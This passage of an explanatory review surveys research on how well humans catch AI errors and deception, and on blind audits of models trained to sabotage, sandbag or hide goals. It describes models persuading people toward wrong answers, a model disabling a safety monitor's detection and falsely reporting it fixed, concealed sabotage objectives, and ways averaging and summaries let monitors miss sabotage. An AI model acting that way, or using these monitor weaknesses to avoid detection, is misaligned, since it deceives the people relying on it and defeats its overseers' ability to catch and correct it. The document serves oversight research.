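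Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less. It also raised accuracy with AI to between 14% and 17%, still far below the accuracy of people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked the answers up. For an operator, the closest equivalent to saying "I don't know" is passing a case to a colleague, which is how the junior intensive-care doctors kept up with their seniors. An answer already on the screen may make operators less likely to do that, but film trivia is weak evidence of how people behave when a patient or customer is involved.

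A model does further harm when it argues for a wrong answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which people were rewarded for accuracy on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who had a financial incentive to persuade them. On each question, the chat partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong option. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer reduced accuracy less, to 62.4%.

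The quiz takers had no special training, and the rules banned web searches and AI tools. They knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Even so, their agreement with Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while their agreement with its correct arguments did not fall significantly. Suspicion alone would have reduced both. The analysis was exploratory, but its result fits Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's finding that people check an automatic aid more thoroughly after they have seen it fail.

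Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a supporting explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may be because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when an honest AI agrees with them.

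People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were no less likely to be misled, and believed false headlines slightly more when an explanation came with them. Explanations were less convincing when their conclusion didn't follow from their premises, so readers could apparently spot some bad reasoning without looking anything up. The explanations came from GPT-3, and newer models make fewer of these reasoning errors. The task did not include a step for checking claims against a source.

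Some training in the subject doesn't remove the problem. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Reading arguments for both possible answers may help a little. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who did so were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong.

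Wrong answers can look better than right ones. On hard questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also quicker and more confident when the model was wrong. Counting disagreement as flagging an error, they caught 22% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 33% of right ones, a d′ of about −0.3. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. But an operator may face a similar selection if automatic tests and earlier reviewers have already removed the obvious errors, because those that remain will tend to be plausible.

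### A deceptive assistant beside the source

None of these experiments compared people trained to find errors with people who weren't. Reviewers could check the answers in some experiments but not in others, and *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this matters.

In that experiment, 917 untrained online participants answered questions about short news and history videos. One group had only the videos, and the others also had an AI assistant that had processed them. For some participants, the assistant gave accurate answers in the first two rounds and, without warning, plausible wrong ones in the third. The videos were at most five minutes long and stayed on the same page throughout.

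In the third round, participants who skipped the part of the video that contained the answer got about 20% of the questions right. Those who watched it scored 5 to 9 percentage points below people who had watched it without any AI. But participants skipped that part for 45% of the answers about the shortest videos and 60% of those about the longer ones. Their confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5, much the same as with an honest assistant or no assistant.

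People chose whether to watch the video, so those who watched may have been more careful, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. Getting people to watch is the harder problem. Only a minority asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video. That share rose from 8–10% with the honest assistant to 14–16% with the deceptive one, so some participants became suspicious.

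Experts often don't check sources either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists judged a system's answers, with citations, to scholarly questions in their own fields. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct, though others found incorrect citations by accident.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Could they check the answer? | Result with wrong AI answers |
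|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Screened readers and programmers | Yes, within 3 or 10 minutes | Catch rate fell to 30–52% after RLHF |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Contractors | Yes, by redoing the sums within 45 seconds | Accuracy fell as training went on |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Untrained public | Not recorded | 9.2% correct, against 27.5% without AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Untrained public | No, the rules forbade it | 55.1% correct, against 70.2% alone |
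| Danry and colleagues | Untrained public | Not part of the task | Stronger belief in false headlines |
| Teng and colleagues | Novice medical students | Unclear | Lower diagnostic accuracy |
| Møller and colleagues | Untrained public | Yes, in a video on the same page | About 20% correct without the source, close to normal with it |

### When time, sources and knowledge help

Access to the source restores most of the catch rate when the source settles the question and the reviewer uses it. Møller and colleagues' videos settled the question for every reviewer, but reviewers used them for about half of the answers. The insurer's handler, who has the policy at hand, is in the same position. A deployer would therefore gain more from requiring handlers to open the cited clause before they can approve a letter than from reminding them that models make mistakes.

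The experiments give less support to the idea that field knowledge alone helps reviewers catch errors. Danry and colleagues measured only how much people thought they knew, and Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled reviewers. Experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammography study. Knowledge should help most when reviewers can use it to reach their own answer or decide which detail to check. The ten specialists presumably knew their literature well, but that couldn't help them catch a false citation they never looked up.

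Time matters when the evidence is in view but takes longer to examine than the reviewer has. Wen and colleagues' readers are the best example. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so most of them had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. People can answer these questions, since the benchmark's correct answers come from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, though those readers also saw no persuasive argument. More time would not have helped Marcoccia and colleagues' participants unless they had found the film themselves.

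No one has yet given reviewers different amounts of time to check the same persuasive errors, so we don't know how extra time would affect the catch rate. But reading the whole passage takes about 15 minutes instead of three, and an operator who needed that long for every case would get through 32 in an eight-hour day instead of 160.

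## Experiments that give reviewers help from an AI

A second AI could shorten the checking by reading a whole case file in seconds and pointing the operator to the passage that matters. AI researchers study such help under the name of scalable oversight, mostly so that people can supervise models that know more than they do. In recent experiments, some kinds of help made reviewers more accurate, and others made them less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

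### People and models make different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments, which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were factual questions or puzzles. In others, which were closer to an operator's work, people judged whether the AI's last message in a conversation was deceptive, whether a record of an agent's actions showed suspicious behaviour, or whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse.

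Three people answered each item alone, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common of the three answers counted as the group's answer. To leave room for improvement, Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the results don't show how often these models go wrong in ordinary use.

Without help, the groups got 62.5% of the items right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3% right. The groups were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the items, which the study calls the opportunity, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, which it calls the risk. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of the items (65.3% plus 12.7%). Both were wrong on the other 22%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar figures.

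In practice it is hard to know whether to believe the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the human's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than if they had always relied on whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

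Rules for deciding when to consult a person failed most often where a deployer would most need them. One rule was based on how consistently the model answered, and another on the content of the question. On the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, both missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times out of five looks confident, so the consistency rule never sends the question to a person.

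### Help that left accuracy flat and corrections down

The people and the AI had different strengths, so showing people the AI's work might have combined those strengths. Shi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in each, to discourage people from simply accepting its top choice. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the person.

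Overall accuracy hardly changed because it rose on items that the AI alone got right and fell sharply on items that the AI got wrong.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. People working alone corrected around 500 of these, while people who saw the candidate answers corrected only around 280. If we count a correction as a catch and the loss of a correct answer as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well people told Sonnet's errors from its correct answers, was roughly 0.4 for people working alone, 0.2 with the candidate answers, and near 0.4 with the smaller questions. The smaller questions seem mainly to have made people more willing to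 agree with the AI.

A manager who compared overall accuracy before and after introducing such an assistant would see almost no change, even though the operators were correcting far fewer of the errors they were meant to catch.

Including the right answer among the candidates didn't help much. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset Liar's Bench, and 16% on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so the written reasons may have persuaded them, or Sonnet's favourite may have seemed plausible to them anyway.

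The smaller questions were meant to leave people the parts that the model was unsure of, but often there were none. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions and had left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

Both methods raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points on one dataset, which tested when laws or medical facts justify treating groups of people differently. People alone had scored 38% on the test items and the two models 72% and 84%, so people could gain a lot by deferring to the models.

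These results need some caution because the raters were online workers, not trained operators, and the comparisons were not randomised. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific, a recruitment site, and have no record of randomly assigning raters to different kinds of help. Eleven people supplied all 1,920 unaided judgements about the household robot, and they may have been unusually able or just better practised.

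On two datasets, the assistants were also weaker than the models used for scoring, because they had no web search. On one of these, a set of search questions, the candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. But this probably doesn't explain the whole result. With the eight datasets weighted equally, individual raters' accuracy on items the AI got wrong still fell by 12.6 points with the candidate answers and 10.8 points with the smaller questions.

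### Deceptive messages and unsafe agents

Three of the datasets bear directly on deception and harmful actions. The table gives the share of test items that each side got right.

| | Liar's Bench (deceptive messages) | SHADE-Arena (suspicious agents) | SafeAgentBench (unsafe robot tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 46.9% | 61.0% | 84.7% |
| People with candidate answers | 42.0% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
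| People with smaller questions | 48.0% | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| Sonnet alone | 46.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% |
| Gemini alone | 42.6% | 71.7% | 83.6% |
| Perfect choice between people and Sonnet | 61.5% | 84.9% | 88.3% |

On Liar's Bench, where the answer is yes or no, neither the people nor the models did better than chance. Choosing perfectly between the people's answers and Sonnet's would have raised overall accuracy by about 15 points. This is only limited support for human oversight, because overall accuracy is not a catch rate and at least part of the human advantage came from avoiding false alarms.

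The clearest example comes from items in which a trading agent reports to its manager. Among the honest reports, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 that the people judged correctly, and the people wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. Among the deceptive reports, Sonnet caught four that the people missed, and the people caught none that Sonnet missed. A person who overrules an AI monitor's false alarms saves the deployer work, but adds little protection against deception that the monitor misses.

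AI help could also lead reviewers to miss a deception. In one conversation, an AI answered a health question in a way that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided people called the second message deceptive, matching the dataset's label. Sonnet's candidate answers included both verdicts, with a reason for each, and two of the three people who saw them chose "not deceptive". Shi and colleagues picked this example because the effect was large, so it isn't typical.

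On SHADE-Arena, people did score higher with both kinds of help, but no higher than the assistant alone. With Gemini's help, they only matched its score. The margins of error are about nine points either way because there were only 106 items. The answer key is also in some doubt, because one transcript labeled innocent contained the data theft that the assistant had described. The label seemed to record whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. If so, a reviewer who caught a failed attempt would lose a point.

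People did best with the household robot, where everyday knowledge is often enough to spot the danger. Excluding the longer tasks, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Their advantage over Sonnet was smaller when they had help from an AI. On detailed unsafe plans, their catch rate fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, though they also wrongly refused fewer safe plans.

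An assistant can also overlook what the reviewer is supposed to find. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used an earlier version of the smaller-questions method on conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. For a conversation about gardening, the assistant produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The final answer was wrong on every deception item, of which there were at most about 30. Shi and colleagues, who built on this work, made the assistant explain how each smaller question related to the task.

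Xu and colleagues also tried showing people a model's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. This is less alarming than a fall in corrections, but here too most of the benefit came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

### Evidence without a verdict

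In both of those studies people saw the AI's answers, so neither shows whether they would do better with only the material behind those answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the two by showing different groups of online workers different parts of the work of an AI fact-checker they had built. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The workers then judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate.

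The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so reviewers had good reason not to trust it blindly. There were ten groups of about 70 people each. One worked without help, and the other nine had some form of it. The table shows six of the ten groups.

| What reviewers saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
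|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasons and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better than no help | Significantly worse than no help |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |

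Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's verdict and reasons helped reviewers more when the verdict was right, but hurt their accuracy when it was wrong. The quotations may have stayed useful even when the verdict was wrong, because a model can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

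Jain and colleagues also found that combining the fact-checker with human reviewers was more accurate than using either alone. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen the quotations. This was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The combination worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On Xu and colleagues' deception items, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so the same approach would have sent people a more or less random selection of items.

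By a later round, the same pool of workers had more experience, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and the evidence, verdict and confidence together made workers less accurate than no help. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers dropping out between rounds rather than from practice. Still, a deployer that tests an assistant on beginners can't assume it will help experienced operators.

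### When research makes reviewers surer of a wrong answer

In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, reviewers looked for evidence themselves. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

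GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% with a list of AI-written questions to guide them. They would have done as well by accepting every answer without checking it. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research on average made them more confident in its answer.

The reviewers' written explanations suggest why. Many had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken this as a sign that it was right. Finding nothing supports the AI's answer only if the reviewer was likely to find a contradiction where one existed. The questions needed specialist knowledge, and people without it may not recognise the relevant rule when they see it.

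The AI-written research questions didn't solve this. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions for checking them. When an answer was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson in the right direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first wave, participants given the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had new instructions and a bonus for correct answers.

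Jain and colleagues' reviewers may have done better partly because their task was easier. A quotation is often enough to check a sentence about a public fact, whereas a few web pages seldom settle a surgical question. The reviewers who saw only quotations also didn't know the fact-checker's verdict, while the freelancers had read GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they began. Delaying the verdict may not be enough, since classifying heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve physicians' results.

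*Confirmation bias* also casts doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. A new analysis of their transcripts found that, on questions of factual knowledge, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when people ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and that people did best when they asked the model nothing.

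People could produce this pattern by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. The team would then outscore both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error. But the pattern doesn't prove that people did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on the experiment's other task, which concerned long stories.

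The strategy stops working as models improve. If an experienced claims handler knows a rule that the model doesn't, they can correct the letters that involve it, but they accept the rest. Once the next version has learned that rule, the handler accepts every letter.

Cross-examination sometimes exposes errors. In the same team's smaller experiment, with 192 people and the older model GPT-3.5, people answered correctly after 72 conversations even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from what the model said under questioning, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* warns that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people or whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

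### Critics and debaters

A reviewer could ask a second AI to list the faults in an AI's answer, then decide which of them are real. CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues' summary of the result, people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

There is little newer evidence on how people use AI critics. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four reviewers rated a conference paper based on one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who rely on the same critique provide little more than one opinion, so their agreement is weak evidence of reliability. The trial covered a single paper, so it is only an illustration.

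A critic is more useful when it points to something the reviewer can look up. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Some praised the AI reviewers for going through a paper's code and finding discrepancies, and one thought this was the only way they had outdone the human reviewers. Anyone who doubts such a criticism can check it against the code. The scientists' remarks are individual comments, though, not a measured success rate.

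In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts judge AI debates about little-known technologies. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is only a little better than guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

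*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference among 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Again, the small average change combined large effects in both directions. Judges who were wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and judges who were right gave up their answer 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the falsehood.

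Both of these debates lasted three rounds, so each side could reply to the other. Jain and colleagues tested a shorter form in which people read one argument for each answer, and so did *Confirmation bias*. Neither found a significant gain in overall accuracy. Debate may need these replies to work, but the studies also differed in their questions and models.

In all of these debates, the researchers made sure one side argued for the truth. An obfuscated argument could still defeat that side, because both debaters are usually copies of the same model and neither may be able to find its flaw.

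### More evidence or another opinion

Help from an AI adds evidence when the reviewer can use it without trusting the AI. Examples are a quotation with a link to its source, a line of code that contradicts the text, and a test that anyone can run. A verdict, a confidence level, a list of candidate answers or a question with the answer already filled in adds another opinion. Criticisms and debates can add either. A debater adds evidence by producing a study that the opponent left out, but not by restating the case more fluently.

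Suppose the insurer gives its claims handler an assistant to check the refusal letter about the burst pipe. If the assistant reports 94% confidence that the citation is correct, the handler has two opinions in favour of refusing the claim. If it shows the cited clause beside the letter, the handler can see that the clause is about rivers, not burst pipes.

An assistant that shares the drafting model's faults will often approve the same wrong letters, and even models from different companies share many faults. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's. Someone who always chose the better of the two models' answers would have been right on 74.9% of the test items, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing between either model's answer and the people's. So a second model added less new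 information than three online workers did, although the workers were no more accurate.

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how different the assistant must be from the model that drafts the letters. Suppose a handler alone catches 37% of wrong letters, as the unaided groups did with Sonnet's errors, but only 21% when the assistant supports the letter. Suppose also that when the assistant objects, the handler agrees with it 75% of the time, as judges did when a correct adviser contradicted them. The assistant would have to object to at least 30% of the wrong letters before the handler caught more with it than without it. These figures come from different tasks, so the threshold is only an illustration, but an insurer could measure it for its own staff with planted errors. An assistant built on the drafting model itself is the most likely to fall short.

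Showing reviewers evidence gives some protection against faults the assistant shares with the model, but not if the assistant chooses what to show. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was often mistaken, but it had no reason to conceal anything. An assistant with the same blind spot or goal as the model could supply accurate quotations and leave out the one page that would expose the error. Ordinary software that opens every cited clause avoids this weakness, but it can expose only wrong citations, not clauses the letter should have mentioned.

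## Blind audits of models trained to sabotage or hide a goal

The reviewers in those experiments usually had only a few minutes to check an answer, sometimes with some evidence. Specialists at a developer can question a model for hours, test it on thousands of invented tasks, and examine its internals and training data. Blind audits measure how much this helps. One group of researchers trains models with a known fault, and another investigates without knowing what the fault is or which models have it. An operator couldn't repeat these audits, but the results give an idea of how much a reviewer with enough skill and access can catch.

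### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden objective. The researchers taught the model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the networks that imitate human ratings during RLHF. One supposed flaw was that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

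Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After some open-ended work, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams traced the behaviour to the flaws in reward models and identified all 52.

Chatting with the model revealed many odd answers, but not the reason for them. When someone asked about the chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said vaguely that it added depth of flavour. Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then read the list of flaws there, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

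The best-performing team found this material after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a network into features that people can often recognise as concepts, and searched for features connected with worrying behaviour in AI models.

The team that failed was the only one without the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to the data. But with only four teams, if the data had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and adds that a real fault may not come with a set of documents that explains it.

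The researchers later checked whether the best team had needed the model's internals. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt found the same documents equally well. But that search worked because the prompt was about AI misbehaviour. A search that starts from a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes, whereas the features active inside the model as it wrote that recipe included some about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

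### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic audits its new models for dangerous tendencies before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five models derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign. One had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and the other had that knowledge and had also studied documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The other three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. One had learned from examples of blatant sabotage, and the other two from subtler examples, though they sometimes did damage openly too.

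The audit began with Petri, an AI agent that invents situations, plays the people and computer systems in them, and tries to bring out bad behaviour in the model it is auditing. An AI judge then scores each transcript. In this audit, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, along with average scores and a summary report for each model.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He estimated the probability of sabotage at above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

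Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts. Still, five models are too few to estimate the catch rate or the false alarm rate precisely. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

Petri's summaries and averages pointed to only one saboteur, the blatant one.

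### How averaging buried the evidence

The AI judge nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts. The evidence got lost when the software condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and a few averages, because many transcripts, including those from the benign models, showed some misbehaviour.

Suppose an erratic but benign model averages 3 out of 10 for misbehaviour over 1,000 transcripts, with a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves the same way except in five transcripts, where it does something terrible and scores 10. Those five raise its average by about 0.035 points. Chance typically makes the averages of two identical models differ by about 0.09, so an auditor can't identify the saboteur from the averages. But an auditor who sorts the transcripts by score will find the five at or near the top.

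Bowman did roughly this, reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Scores for bizarre behaviour not prompted by the situation were particularly useful. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's misbehaviour detection and reported the problem fixed. In another, a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic appeared in the model's reasoning text. One transcript like that can decide an audit even if the rest are ordinary, but in an average it is only one bad score among hundreds.

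Sorting also makes the reading easier. In the example, sabotage occurs in one transcript in 200, but it could occur in one in six of the 30 with the highest scores. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rarer, than in the laboratory, which suggests that people do better when targets are this common. But if the judge gives a subtle act of sabotage a low score, the human reader never sees it.

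The human's contribution also depended on the benign models, which were unusually erratic. One of them gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Petri would have succeeded without Bowman if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three would then have stood out on their averages.

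The audit was easy in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and some of the models stated their intent. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Even so, Bowman didn't find all the incriminating evidence.

If a model sabotaged its work only through small, plausible mistakes, no single transcript would prove it, so auditors would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks with what it should achieve. This may be the only way to detect many slight acts of sabotage, though averages can hide a few severe ones. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors make such comparisons effectively.

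### When the models conceal

Other researchers have audited models trained not to reveal their secrets, mostly using AI agents as investigators. An agent can repeat an investigation many times, which a person can't do after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

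Anthropic gave its agent the same model that the four human teams had investigated, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise a correct answer among the ten. A different agent, built, like Petri, to provoke bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

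*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) assembled a much larger collection of 56 test models. Each had one of 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and additional training had made it reluctant to admit this. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It named ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any was right.

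Even under this generous rule, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. Of 12 additional tools, the best sent the model many varied prompts and raised the rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Giving the agent summaries of transcripts from Petri lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to follow up on what Petri had flagged. Some misread good evidence. The summaries for one model described it becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. A summary can evidently discourage an AI investigator from investigating on its own, much as an AI's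 verdict does with people.

Narrower behaviours are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme actions, but only when a user already held certain views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Auditors who had only the models' outputs found nothing in more than 3,000 responses, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the best of five techniques detected the loyalty in 17% of its attempts on one model, while the other four still found nothing on that model.

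Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training examples for how worrying they were. When one in eight training examples was harmful, seven examples got the top rating, and five of those were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, three got the top rating, and one of those was harmful. The first sample would be expected to contain 12 or 13 harmful examples, so the screen probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past the screen.

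In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), specialists with access to model internals also could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose.

None of these rates measures how often an audit would catch a real model with a hidden goal. The AuditBench investigator was a small model, and stronger investigators may do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that researchers gave each test model one narrow fault, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually over a model's whole training.

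### The access ladder

Auditors can work from a model's outputs alone, or from a large collection of transcripts, its reasoning text, its internals and its training data. These are listed roughly in order of how hard they are for an outsider to get.

Reasoning text can reveal intentions that the finished work doesn't. AISI gave models simulated research tasks in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and in most of those its reasoning didn't match its output, which a reviewer with only the output would have missed. However, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, warns that future models may reason internally instead of in text that people can read, which would deprive reviewers of this evidence.

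Access to a model's internal activity can partly make up for missing training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the audit of the model with the hidden objective, this time without giving the automated auditor the model's training data. The auditor found the objective less than 3% of the time with other tools, and 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that describes the internal activity in words. To build it, Anthropic trained one copy of a model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the original activity from them. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate.

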